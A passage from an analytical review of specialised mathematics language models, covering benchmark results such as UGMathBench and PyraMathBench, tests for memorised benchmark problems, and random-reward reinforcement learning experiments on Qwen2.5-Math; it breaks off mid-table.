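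This makes the hard version better at detecting memorised methods, but a low score on it is more difficult to interpret. The problems are harder as well as different, so a model that had never seen MATH would also do worse. Separating the effects of memorisation and difficulty would require comparison with a general model that does equally well on the originals, as with GSM-Plus. Scores are also hard to interpret because switching between two marking programs changed one model's score on this test by 28 points.

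### Undergraduate problems in three versions

*UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) differs more from the usual training problems than the benchmarks above. It contains 5,062 problems from the online homework system of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, covering 16 subjects, including calculus, differential equations, probability and abstract algebra. The system generates each problem from a program with random values so that students can't copy from each other, and the benchmark includes three versions of each. Students answered 56.5% of a sample of 100 problems correctly at the first attempt.

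The researchers report the average accuracy over the three versions and the effective accuracy, which counts a problem only if the model solves all three. They call the difference between the two the reasoning gap. A model that applied the right method correctly every time would have a gap of zero. If a model's successes on the three versions were independent, an average accuracy of 43.7% would give an effective accuracy of 0.437³, or about 8%.

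All the models were instruction-tuned and answered without worked examples, which is the kind of prompt that suits them.

| Model | Kind | Average accuracy | Right on all three versions | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | general | 10.6% | 4.4% | 42% |
| Mathstral 7B | specialised | 28.5% | 17.9% | 63% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | general | 36.4% | 25.2% | 69% |
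| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | specialised | 43.7% | 32.5% | 74% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | general | 47.8% | 35.8% | 75% |
| Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct | specialised | 57.0% | 45.9% | 80% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | specialised | 29.2% | 19.2% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | general | 60.4% | 49.9% | 83% |

The Qwen2 pairs are the clearest evidence in favour of specialisation. On university homework problems, Qwen2-Math leads the general model of the same size by 7.4 points at 7B and 9.3 at 72B. On the school competition problems in MATH, the leads were 6.2 and 9.4 points. The comparison is loose because the MATH scores are for base models and the others are for instruction-tuned ones, but the lead is evidently about as large on the university problems. This is a better result than the fine-tuned models had on GSM1k and GSM-Plus. A likely reason is that Qwen2-Math was trained on 700 billion tokens of general mathematical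 text before any fine-tuning, whereas the others were trained mainly on problems like those in GSM8K.

The specialised models are also more consistent. Qwen2-Math-7B solves all three versions of about a third of the problems, four times as many as expected if its successes on each version were independent. The reasoning gap is almost the same for both kinds of model, at around 11 points, so here too the specialised models do better only on a relative measure, with the gap taken as a share of average accuracy.

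Xu and colleagues tested whether the gap can reveal contamination. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on MetaMath's training set with part of one version of UGMathBench mixed in. The gap was 3.4 points with 5% of that version in the mix and 4.6 points with 20%. Leaked problems widen the gap only slightly, so the 11-point gaps of ordinary models are unlikely to come mainly from leaks. More often, the models make mistakes on one version and not on another. Calculation slips were the most common errors the researchers found when they reviewed the mistakes of OpenAI's o1-mini, the best model they tested.

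Xu and colleagues write that specialised models typically outperform their general counterparts, and their results support this for models from the same family but not across families. The general Qwen2-7B-Instruct beats DeepSeekMath-7B-RL by 7 points and Mathstral by 8, although both had far more mathematics training. Qwen2 appeared some months after DeepSeekMath, and its general training was good enough to outweigh the older model's specialisation. At 7 billion parameters, choosing the specialised model over the general one would have meant picking the weaker model in two cases out of three.

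## Testing for memorised benchmark problems

New problems show how much of a specialised model's lead carries over, but they can't show whether the model met the old problems in training. Researchers often use the word contamination for three separate claims about that:

1. The test problem was in the training data.
2. The model can recall the problem or its answer without working it out.
3. The model's score depends on that recall and would be lower without it.

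A model may train on a problem and retain nothing of it, or it may recall a problem that it could have solved anyway. Its benchmark score is too high only if it solved some problems because it remembered them, which is harder to test than whether it trained on those problems or can recall them.

### Filters and what passes them

Developers try to prevent contamination by deleting training text that overlaps with the test set. A test problem may be in the middle of a long web page, so they look for shared runs of words, normally ten or thirteen words long. For Qwen2.5-Math, Yang and colleagues looked for runs of thirteen words after removing irrelevant punctuation and symbols. They checked the pretraining text against GSM8K, MATH and similar sets, and the later training examples against every test on which they report a score.

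Shorter runs catch more altered problems but also more harmless text. In a 21-word problem, changing the eleventh word leaves two runs of ten, which a ten-word filter still catches and a 13-word filter misses. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, counted one stock ending of competition problems, "Express your answer as a common fraction", 6,519 times in the training corpus of the open model OLMo 2, and a seven-word filter would delete every page that contains it.

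Yang and colleagues print three pairs of problems that their filter caught, each with one problem from the training half of MATH and one from the test half. Besides the pair about remainders, one pair asks how many whole numbers n from 1 to 1000 make a fraction a terminating decimal. The fraction is n/1400 in the training version (answer 142) and n/1375 in the test version (answer 90). In the third pair, Krista saves one cent on a Sunday and doubles the amount she saves every day. The question is on which day her total first passes $2 in the training version (a Sunday) or $5 in the test version (a Monday). Other developers may well have kept such training problems, since they belong to the official training set.

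The filter caught these pairs because they share long runs of words, 17 for the fractions problem. It would miss a translation or a rephrased question such as "How many of the fractions 1/1375, 2/1375, …, 1000/1375 have a finite decimal expansion?", which also has the answer 90 but shares no run of 13 words with the test problem. Such text can matter because *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) cites work in which fine-tuning on rephrased test problems significantly affected scores.

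Qwen's filter has a second gap. Yang and colleagues deleted a text with a 13-word match only if its longest common subsequence with the test problem (the longest series of words that occur in both in the same order) also exceeded a ratio of 0.6. They describe this rule as a way to miss fewer cases, but an extra condition can only let more text through. They also don't specify which length they divide by to get the ratio. If it is the length of the training document, a long web page that quotes one test problem in full would pass.

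Anand searched the whole of OLMo 2's open training corpus for a run of 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough. The corpus contained the run from 183 of 346 problems (52.9%), typically three times. It contained 25-word runs, which are very unlikely to match by chance, from 77 of 219 problems (35.2%). In a corpus of general web text, the figures were 8.1% and 6.8%, so most of the copies are in data collected for mathematics. Specialised models train on far more of that data than general ones do, so they are at greater risk of having memorised test problems.

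### The partial-prompt test

Alibaba hasn't published the text on which it trained Qwen, so outsiders can only look for traces of test problems in what the models write. Wu and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Keep the first 60% of a benchmark problem and cut off the rest. (They also try 40% and 80%.)
2. Give the fragment to the model as plain text, without instructions or a chat template, and always take the most likely next token.
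3. Check whether the model's continuation matches the missing part of the problem exactly.
4. Check whether the text that follows contains the right answer to the original problem.

One problem in MATH-500 begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only this first 40% of the problem, the general model Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7, the number of divisors of 24 greater than 1. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors, and added five answer choices. Nothing in the fragment points to 2²⁴, so a model can't work it out through mathematical skill.

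The table gives the share of problems that each model restored exactly from the first 60%. AMC and AIME are American school competitions.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (specialised) | Qwen2.5-7B (its parent) | Llama-3.1-8B (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
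| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models score zero on the last two tests, which appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. On MATH-500, the specialised model restores 273 problems and its parent 106. The difference is hard to explain, since Yang and colleagues had filtered the mathematical corpus against MATH. Either copies got past the filter, or the extra training made it easier for the model to produce text the parent had already stored. Wu and colleagues' results fit both explanations.

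General models also recall benchmark problems. Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer general model, restores 43.6% of MATH-500, and the smaller 8B and 4B base models in its series restore 32.0% and 21.8%.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on more models and added a control outside mathematics, the factual questions of SimpleQA. Given 80% of each MATH-500 problem, three Qwen models reached the right answer 58% to 60% of the time, and a small Llama model did so 2.8% of the time. The Qwen models had no consistent advantage in restoring SimpleQA questions, so they aren't just better at finishing any text. But the Llama model restored 19.9% of the SimpleQA questions exactly. A model can apparently complete many questions from their first 80% whether or not it has memorised them, which casts doubt on the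 paper's description of the test as "high-precision".

### False alarms and missed cases

Anand's audit measures how often the test gives a wrong result. He ran the test on seven open models, using MATH-500 and, as a control, 60 problems from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. AIME 2026 came after all seven models, and AIME 2025 came after four of them.

Besides exact matches, the audit uses a looser criterion, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. It flags a problem if the score is at least 0.75. If every number and sign counts as a word, a 60% cut of the remainder problem in MATH leaves nine words for the model to complete, "… + 9 + 10 is divided by 9?". A model that had seen only the training version would end with 8, not 9. That isn't an exact match, but eight of the nine words agree, so ROUGE-L is 0.89 and the looser criterion flags a test problem that the model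 may never have seen.

Short remainders cause many of the flags. The share of MATH-500 problems with eight words or fewer left is 36% after a 60% cut and 73% after an 80% cut. With the looser criterion and a 60% cut, Anand flagged 31.5% of these short-remainder problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 5.5% of problems with at least 25 words left. For each of the seven models, between 49% and 73% of all flags came from problems with short remainders. Stock phrases explain about a fifth of the flags. More often, the beginning of a problem determines its end, for instance when the last words repeat a quantity that the problem has already defined.

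On the control problems, the false alarm rate depended heavily on where Anand cut the text. With a cut at 80%, even exact matching flagged 8.6% of cases across the seven models, and 6.2% on AIME 2026 alone, which none of them can have seen. AIME problems tend to end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and a cut at 80% often leaves only that for the model to complete. With cuts at 40% and 60%, exact matching produced no false alarms.

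Wu and colleagues' headline figure of 54.6% therefore comes from the safer version of the test. The zero rate of false alarms may still slightly understate lucky matches on MATH-500, because AIME problems are generally longer and leave more text to guess. A better guide is how often Anand's other models restored MATH-500 problems exactly. The five that aren't Qwen2.5-Instruct models did so for 1.2% to 3.0% of the problems, far below 54.6%, and some of those matches may be real recall.

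To separate recall from predictable endings, Anand compared each model with models from other families on the same problem. He kept a flag only if the model's ROUGE-L was at least 0.75 and the median for the other families was below 0.5. At a 60% cut, this reduced the share of MATH-500 problems flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%, and the share for models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family to between 0.6% and 1.6%. The Qwen2.5 signal stayed between 9.8% and 12.0% at all three cuts, so it is specific to Qwen2.5 and doesn't come from predictable endings.

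The test also seems to miss some cases of contamination. DeepSeek made two of the audited models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math base models on the output of its reasoning model R1. The 7B version restored only 2.6% of MATH-500 exactly, although Wu and colleagues report 54.6% for its base model. They also report a similar drop for Qwen3-14B, from 43.6% for the base model to 7.4% for the instruction-tuned version. Anand suggests, without claiming to have proved it, that such a model may still benefit from contamination after losing the ability to recite the problems. Tuned models may also tend to respond to a fragment of a problem rather than continue it, in which case the test would miss problems they still remember.

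OLMo 2's successor, Olmo 3, shows how loosely presence in the training data and recall can be connected. Its own corpus has no public search index, so Anand used the two corpora he could search as a stand-in. He flagged 1 of the 28 problems that occur in the general web text and 16 of the 163 that occur in neither corpus. If training on a problem led reliably to recall, the rates should be the other way round. (Olmo 3's developers did remove MATH problems from the later stages of its training.)

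Anand's audit covered only tuned and distilled models, not Qwen2.5-Math or any other base model, so his corrections don't apply directly to the 54.6% figure.

### Recall without the full problem

A higher recall rate doesn't translate directly into a higher score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B recalls 33 percentage points more of MATH-500 than its parent, but scores only 4.6 points higher when both are given only the problem. Qwen3-14B and its base model have recall rates of 7.4% and 43.6%, but both score 74.0%.

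Recall rates are easy to misuse. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Causal Discovery Using LLMs as Concept Mastery Simulators* (Okita, 2026) estimates that at most 214 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's 393 correct answers on MATH-500 might come from contamination. The estimate is 54.6% of 393, but 54.6% is the base model's recall rate on all 500 problems. The 273 problems that the base model restored could all be among the 393, so 214 isn't an upper limit. Restoring a problem also doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved it without having seen it before.

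Wu and colleagues' fourth step is more informative about scores, because it measures how many problems a model answers correctly when most of each problem is missing.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whole problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 40% only | Qwen2.5-7B, whole problem | Qwen2.5-7B, first 40% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 72.2% | 41.2% | 67.6% | 18.4% |
| AMC | 53.0% | 43.4% | 43.4% | 22.9% |
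| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 7.0% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 4.0% |

On AIME 2024, the specialised model answers four of the 30 problems correctly whether it is given the whole text or only the first 40%. On AIME 2025, it answers five correctly with the whole text and none with the first 40%. A few correct answers from partial text are luck, since only the final number is graded, but Llama-3.1-8B scores just 2.0% on MATH-500 when given the first 40% of each problem.

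Qwen2.5-Math can therefore answer about 41% of MATH-500 from recall alone. Given the full problem, however, the model might work out many of the same answers without recall, and then its score would be no lower if the problems had never leaked. To test this, researchers have to change either the training or the model.

### Random rewards and RandomCalculation

Wu and colleagues investigated the question by training models with reinforcement learning on wrong rewards. In one version, each solution earned 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. In another, a solution earned the reward if it matched the most common wrong answer among the model's own attempts. Both versions noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score, but they had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or even harmed it. Part of the gain came from recovering performance lost to the chat template, but the researchers still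 had to explain why such training didn't wreck the model.

Their explanation is that clipping in GRPO makes likely tokens even more likely when rewards are random. Random rewards push a token's probability up about as often as down, so the updates cancel out on average. Once the probability has moved more than 20% from its old value, clipping removes any further push in that direction, leaving only pushes back towards the old value. For a token with probability 0.50, the limits are 0.40 and 0.60, and the probability stays roughly the same. For a token with probability 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies, and clipping helps bring the token's probability back up after a fall but never back down after a rise.

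On MATH-500, Qwen already assigned high probability to the digits of its final answers before this training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to memorisation. If so, random rewards would strengthen memorised answers once the model had learned the expected answer format.

Alternatively, Qwen2.5-Math may be better at mathematics than Llama, so that its preferred answers are usually right and strengthening them helps. The mechanism can't be used to tell which explanation is correct, because it works on any likely token, whether the token is likely because of memorisation or skill.

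To separate them, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, and called the result RandomCalculation. The program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing at random. There are 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps, all generated after Qwen2.5 came out. One five-step problem is

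45² − (94/6) / ( (76/4)/(19/5) − 35³ ) + 81²

The inner bracket is 5 − 42,875 = −42,870. Dividing 94/6 by it gives about −0.000365, and the result is 2,025 + 0.000365 + 6,561 = 8,586.000365.

With the chat template, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models fell gradually as the number of steps grew. Without it, accuracy peaked at three steps and then fell. Step-by-step calculation should produce a decline like this, because a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would solve 77% of five-step problems and 60% of ten-step ones.

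Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for validation. A right-or-wrong reward would rarely have come out as right on answers with so many decimals, so they used a graded one. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 · min( |a − b|, 1 ) − 0.5 · min( |a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1 )

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8,500 to the problem above loses the full 0.5 for its absolute error but only 0.005 for its relative error, and earns 0.495.

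With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers made training unstable and brought at most small gains on five-step problems. Those gains, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the model learning the answer format, faded on ten-step problems. Inverted rewards caused performance to collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that this rules out skill as the explanation, but it rules out only the simple version, in which a strong model benefits from random rewards on any mathematics. Besides being new, RandomCalculation tests different skills from MATH-500. It has no words to interpret and hardly any mathematical ideas, but it requires a great deal of long decimal arithmetic, at which a model without a calculator is likely to be unsure. Tokens in its ten-step answers typically started at a probability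 of around 0.5, where random rewards have little effect. A model that was good at school algebra and bad at long division would show the same results without any memorisation. Wu and colleagues also changed the reward formula between the two tests. New competition problems would have been a closer control than arithmetic.

With correct rewards, Qwen exceeded its best-of-16 score, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed its own. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Qwen is stronger at mathematics. Skill and memorisation probably both contribute to Qwen's MATH-500 score.

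### Weakening the memory inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training it with spurious rewards of this kind. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Yan and colleagues copied the activity of single layers from the trained model into the original one, and traced the gain on MATH-500 mainly to layers 18 to 20.

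They then restored the original weights in part of those three layers and left the rest of the trained model unchanged. Training had raised accuracy from 78% to 98% on a sample of MATH-500 problems that they regard as leaked, and restoring the weights lowered it to 86%. On a sample from LiveMathBench, which has no known leaks, accuracy stayed at 70%.

In a second, more selective experiment, Yan and colleagues halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a detector gave that layer's activity a high score for signs of leakage. They tested this on the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model got wrong before the training and right after it. The detector fired on 79 of the 128 problems, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong. On AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench the detector never fired, so the model was not altered and its scores didn't change. Those unchanged scores show little about whether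 halving the neurons' activity harms ordinary reasoning.

So for at least those 19 problems, 15% of the newly solved ones, the right answer seems to depend on the circuit that Yan and colleagues identified. The true share may be larger, since halving the activity might not remove the memory entirely. But they count every problem that went from wrong to right as leaked, and a better answer format could have caused some of those changes. They accept that explanation for LiveMathBench, where the small gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random.

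### How later training hides and revives contamination

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* points out that the most direct way to measure how much a model's score depends on having seen the test problems is to add them to its training data on purpose and see how much the score rises. This method is expensive. An early study that used it, on models with only 124 million parameters, found modest gains in scores.

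Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, did the same with larger models and also tracked what happened afterwards. They continued the pretraining of four small general models, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Google's Gemma 3, on 25 billion tokens. In one run they inserted five copies each of the GSM8K test set and a programming test into the first 2 billion tokens. A control run used the same text without the copies.

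The GSM8K score of the contaminated Qwen2.5-1.5B jumped when the model reached the copies of the test problems, then fell back to the control's level as pretraining continued. Checking the base model at that point would have revealed almost no sign of contamination. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on the official GSM8K training problems, which contain no test problems. This brought back the effect of the contamination. After either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, the contaminated version again scored higher than the control, usually by more than two points and by up to four.

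An effect of this size is hard to see in a single model. With 1,319 problems and scores near 70%, the gap between two models has a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points, and Kocyigit and Yildirim's intervals don't include chance variation between training runs. The effect is more convincing because it appears consistently across several models and both tests. The Qwen2.5 starting points may also have seen some benchmark problems, in which case the measured effect of adding five more copies would understate the full effect.

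After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models led only on GSM8K itself. After GRPO, they also led on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, though by less. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning turned the leaked problems into more general skill. This test doesn't justify that conclusion, because a model that had memorised the GSM8K originals might well do better on the altered versions too. Entirely new problems, such as those in GSM1k, would have been a better test.

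Later training can also remove the signs of contamination while the benefit remains. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data that included test problems, and several of the ten detection methods they tried detected the contamination. After a short round of ordinary reinforcement learning on clean problems, the methods became less accurate, but the model's score stayed inflated. Averaged over six tests, it solved 45.6% of problems, compared with 40.5% for a model that had gone through the same two stages with clean data.

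Detectors that use the probability a model assigns to a text, as in Zhang and colleagues' work on GSM1k, are least reliable for finished models. Most specialised models in use have been through reinforcement learning. If the developer hasn't published the training data, a negative result from a detector is weak evidence that such a model never trained on the test.

### The lead on problems from 2025

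Comparing models on problems published after their release requires no detector for memorisation. Wu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its general counterpart on such problems, using each model's own chat template and averaging results over 16 answers per problem.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.0% | 73.7% | 8.3 |
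| AIME 2025 | 10.6% | 5.2% | 5.4 |
| LiveMathBench | 11.2% | 10.3% | 0.9 |

The lead appears smaller on new problems, but the benchmarks are too limited to confirm this. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and LiveMathBench has 100 that are so hard for both models that their scores can't differ much. For scores near 10% on 100 problems, the 95% interval for the difference could extend eight points on either side. The LiveMathBench result is therefore consistent with no lead and with one as large as on MATH-500. A decisive test would need many hundreds of problems published after the models' release, easy enough for a 7B model to solve about half of them.

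## Results when the mathematical task takes another form

Nearly all the tests so far grade a model on its final answer to a problem. People who work with numbers also need to pick the relevant figures out of a text, check whether a claim follows from them, or turn a description into equations. These tasks need the same mathematics, and often less of it. Specialised models keep much of their lead when the task still ends in a calculation. When it doesn't, results are mixed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fails almost completely at listing the numbers in problems it can usually solve.

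### Ten tasks from one word problem

*PyraMathBench* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits 7,404 existing problems into smaller tasks, giving 32,505 questions including the original problems. Some of the problems include pictures, but the mathematics models were tested only on the ten text tasks.

The guide for annotators uses a problem about a rectangular garden with an area of 30 square metres and a perimeter of 22 metres. The question is how long and how wide the garden is. The smaller tasks made from it include:

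- writing the problem as equations, 2(L + W) = 22 and L × W = 30
- solving those equations, which gives 6 and 5
- listing the numbers needed to solve the problem, 30 and 22
- listing the numbers that have units, 30 (square metres) and 22 (metres)

For a numerical answer ŷ and a reference answer y, the score is

100 − 10,000 · |ŷ − y| / max(1, y, ŷ)

with a minimum of 0. If the reference is 30, an answer of 29.9 earns 67 points, and an answer more than 1% off earns nothing. A model that gives the garden's dimensions when the prompt asks for the numbers in the problem therefore scores zero.

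Ouyang and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning and took the median score of three attempts. They used the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reinforcement-learning version of DeepSeekMath. For the last five rows of the table, they added to the prompt that the model didn't need to solve or answer the word problem.

| Task | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeekMath-7B | Llama-3.1-8B (general) | Qwen2.5-14B (general) |
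|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the word problem | 82.5 | 59.3 | 72.3 | 91.1 |
| Do arithmetic | 95.1 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Solve equations | 97.4 | 90.6 | 86.8 | 98.6 |
| Put numbers in order | 91.5 | 64.6 | 81.2 | 96.0 |
| Choose the right definition of a formula | 77.3 | 21.5 | 59.5 | 79.4 |
| Write the problem as an expression or equations | 48.4 | 34.7 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| Choose the operations that a solution needs | 45.9 | 54.7 | 76.7 | 62.7 |
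| Name the theorem or formula needed | 19.2 | 40.1 | 55.2 | 83.5 |
| List the numbers needed | 9.7 | 74.9 | 72.7 | 80.9 |
| List the numbers that have units | 3.5 | 55.4 | 24.3 | 36.6 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores ten points higher than Llama-3.1-8B on complete word problems and six points higher on arithmetic, but 63 points lower on listing the numbers needed to solve a problem.

The names of the last two tasks are misleading. Ouyang and colleagues call them "Number Conversion" (in places "Numerical Categorization") and "Unit Conversion", but both prompts ask only for a list, without any categorizing or converting. The score of 3.5 therefore doesn't show that Qwen2.5-Math can't convert units.

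Across all ten tasks, the specialised models Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeekMath average 57 and 58, while Llama averages 67. The average is a poor measure of Qwen2.5-Math's mathematical ability, because two listing tasks produce most of its deficit. Without those two tasks, it averages 70 and Llama 72.

### Why the listing scores collapse

Ouyang and colleagues mainly blame poor instruction following. They write that the specialised models, when asked only to extract or restate something, often calculate the answer anyway. Their published examples show DeepSeekMath doing this when asked to turn a problem into an expression. They don't count how often it happens, and one of the two tasks they name as affected involves images, which neither specialised model took as input. They probably meant the listing task instead.

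The scores give a better test of the diagnosis. If Qwen2.5-Math calculates no matter what the prompt asks for, it should do well when the task is to calculate and badly when it isn't. The scores fit this prediction almost exactly. Qwen2.5-Math beats Llama on all five tasks in the upper half of the table, averaging 89 against 78, and trails on all five in the lower half, averaging 25 against 57.

Weak mathematics is probably not the cause. Working out the garden's dimensions requires the numbers 30 and 22, and Qwen2.5-Math scores 82.5 on whole problems, so it must usually find the numbers it then fails to list.

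Grading is a more serious rival explanation, since differences in answer format have moved other scores by tens of points, but the marking program can evidently read Qwen2.5-Math's lists. The model scores above 90 on solving systems of equations and on putting numbers in order, and both tasks require a list as the answer. Grading probably does lower every model's score on the units task, because the prompt doesn't specify whether to write the unit beside each number. Even the much larger GPT-4o scores only 69.7 on it. The listing task is also somewhat ambiguous about which numbers a solution "needs", which may be why Claude Opus 4.6 scores 91.8 on whole problems and 69.8 on listing. Neither problem comes close to explaining a score of 9.7.

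Qwen2.5-Math fails mostly because it doesn't follow instructions. It may ignore the line telling it not to solve the problem, or it may have seen too few tasks of this kind in training to recognise them, and the table doesn't show which. A few worked examples might help in the second case, but Ouyang and colleagues tested only zero-shot prompts. Those prompts also begin by telling the model that it can solve mathematical problems accurately, which probably encouraged it to solve the problem.

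The diagnosis fits DeepSeekMath much less well, even though the published examples come from its own answers. It matches Llama at listing the needed numbers and has the best score of the four models on the units task. Its weak scores include 59.3 on whole word problems, where the prompt does ask for a calculation. That score probably reflects answer format more than mathematics. Ouyang and colleagues note that its formats were inconsistent, and its GSM8K score also varied widely with the prompt.

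The table leaves out the general 7B model, which is the direct counterpart to Qwen2.5-Math. The general Qwen2.5 model in the table has 14 billion parameters, twice as many. Size can't explain the gap between 80.9 and 9.7 on the listing task, because Llama scores 72.7 with only eight billion parameters, but it could easily explain the nine-point gap on whole word problems. Without the general 7B model, these results don't show whether the mathematical training removed an ability or the smaller Qwen model never had it.

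### Judging whether a statement is true

Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, compared models of the same size and family. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In this paper's version, the answer depends on a number. If Sam had 9 dimes and his dad gave him 7, "Sam has 16 dimes now" is true and "Sam has 7 dimes now" is false. If his dad gave him "more dimes", "Sam has 16 dimes now" could be true or false, so the right answer is "Maybe".

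The main set has 18,243 pairs in five groups: arithmetic, comparisons with "more than" and "less than", comparisons between two stated quantities, digits against number words (16 and sixteen), and units (40 mm and 4 cm). The models had no worked examples and no chain of thought, which handicaps any model that normally calculates in writing. Mahendra and colleagues conclude that mathematics models beat their general counterparts only on arithmetic. The table gives accuracy for two pairs of instruction-tuned 7B models. DeepSeek built its code model from the general model DeepSeek-LLM, and then built DeepSeekMath from the code model.

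| Task | Pairs of sentences | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math | DeepSeek-LLM | DeepSeekMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5,869 | 55.5% | 61.9% | 48.1% | 56.7% |
| "More than" and "less than" | 9,120 | 57.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 38.1% |
| Two stated quantities | 976 | 72.2% | 72.9% | 56.1% | 53.5% |
| Digits and number words | 986 | 93.0% | 96.5% | 96.2% | 92.2% |
| Units | 1,292 | 83.1% | 85.1% | 78.3% | 79.7% |

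The conclusion holds in a weaker form. With three more pairs from the study (Qwen2, Mistral and InternLM2), arithmetic is the only task on which the specialised model is more accurate in all five pairs, by 0.4 to 8.6 points. On the other tasks, the more accurate model varies from pair to pair. Qwen2.5-Math is at least as accurate as its general counterpart on every task, while InternLM2's mathematics model scores 19 points lower than the general model on digits and number words.

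The result for arithmetic also depends on the measure. Mahendra and colleagues report macro F1 as well, which gives equal weight to a model's performance on "True", "False" and "Maybe". Qwen2.5-Math scores lower than its general counterpart on arithmetic by this measure, 0.451 to 0.509, because it almost never answers "Maybe", the correct answer when a sum can't be done. It gave that answer to about one of the 971 arithmetic pairs that call for it, while the general model did so for 37.7% of them. On the other 4,898 pairs, which have a definite answer, Qwen2.5-Math was right about 74% of the time and the general model 59%.

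Specialised models behaved in much the same way on the altered GSM8K problems with missing information. A model can behave this way without specialised mathematical training, since the general Llama-3.1-8B also found just 4.6% of the "Maybe" pairs. Within the Qwen family, though, the specialised version clearly shows this behaviour, much more than the general version does.

The units result helps to interpret the 3.5 on *PyraMathBench*. Qwen2.5-Math is at least as good as its general counterpart at recognising that 40 mm equals 4 cm, so it can still handle units. It does well when the question allows only three answers and badly when it has to produce a list instead of a solution. This supports the instruction-following explanation, but confirming it would require testing the general Qwen2.5-7B on the listing task.

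Ouyang and colleagues suggest a cause as well, that excessive fine-tuning or reinforcement learning may narrow a model. They tested only one version of each mathematics model, so they had no way to check. Mahendra and colleagues tested DeepSeekMath at all three stages:

| Task | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 43.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
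| "More than" and "less than" | 42.3% | 49.7% | 38.1% |
| Two stated quantities | 42.0% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Digits and number words | 53.2% | 77.6% | 92.2% |
| Units | 56.7% | 71.8% | 79.7% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on all five tasks. Reinforcement learning raised it further on four but lowered it by more than 11 points on the fifth. Overall, these results are poor support for the idea that later training causes the damage.

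Training on the form of the task also matters a good deal. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model trained on sentence pairs and not specially on mathematics, scored 68.9% on "more than" and "less than", above every mathematics model. It scored only 45.1% on arithmetic.

### Competition problems retold as stories

In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the harder levels of MATH-500 as practical situations, keeping the final answers the same. One AIME problem concerns three whole numbers no larger than 3⁶, or 729. In the story version, these become the settings of three components in an energy system, each at most 729. For the AIME problems, they also wrote a version with hidden conditions. In this example, three drones each take a number of steps below some power of 3, and the model is told only that 250 steps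 are allowed and 2,000 are not. It has to work out that the limit is 729, the only power of 3 that fits.

OpenAI's o1-mini drafted the rewrites, and three experts checked that each was equivalent to its original. The comparison is fair only if the story requires the same mathematics. Cao and colleagues then averaged 16 answers per problem for each open model.

| Model | Origin | AIME 2024, original | Story | Hidden conditions | MATH-500, original | Story |
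|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
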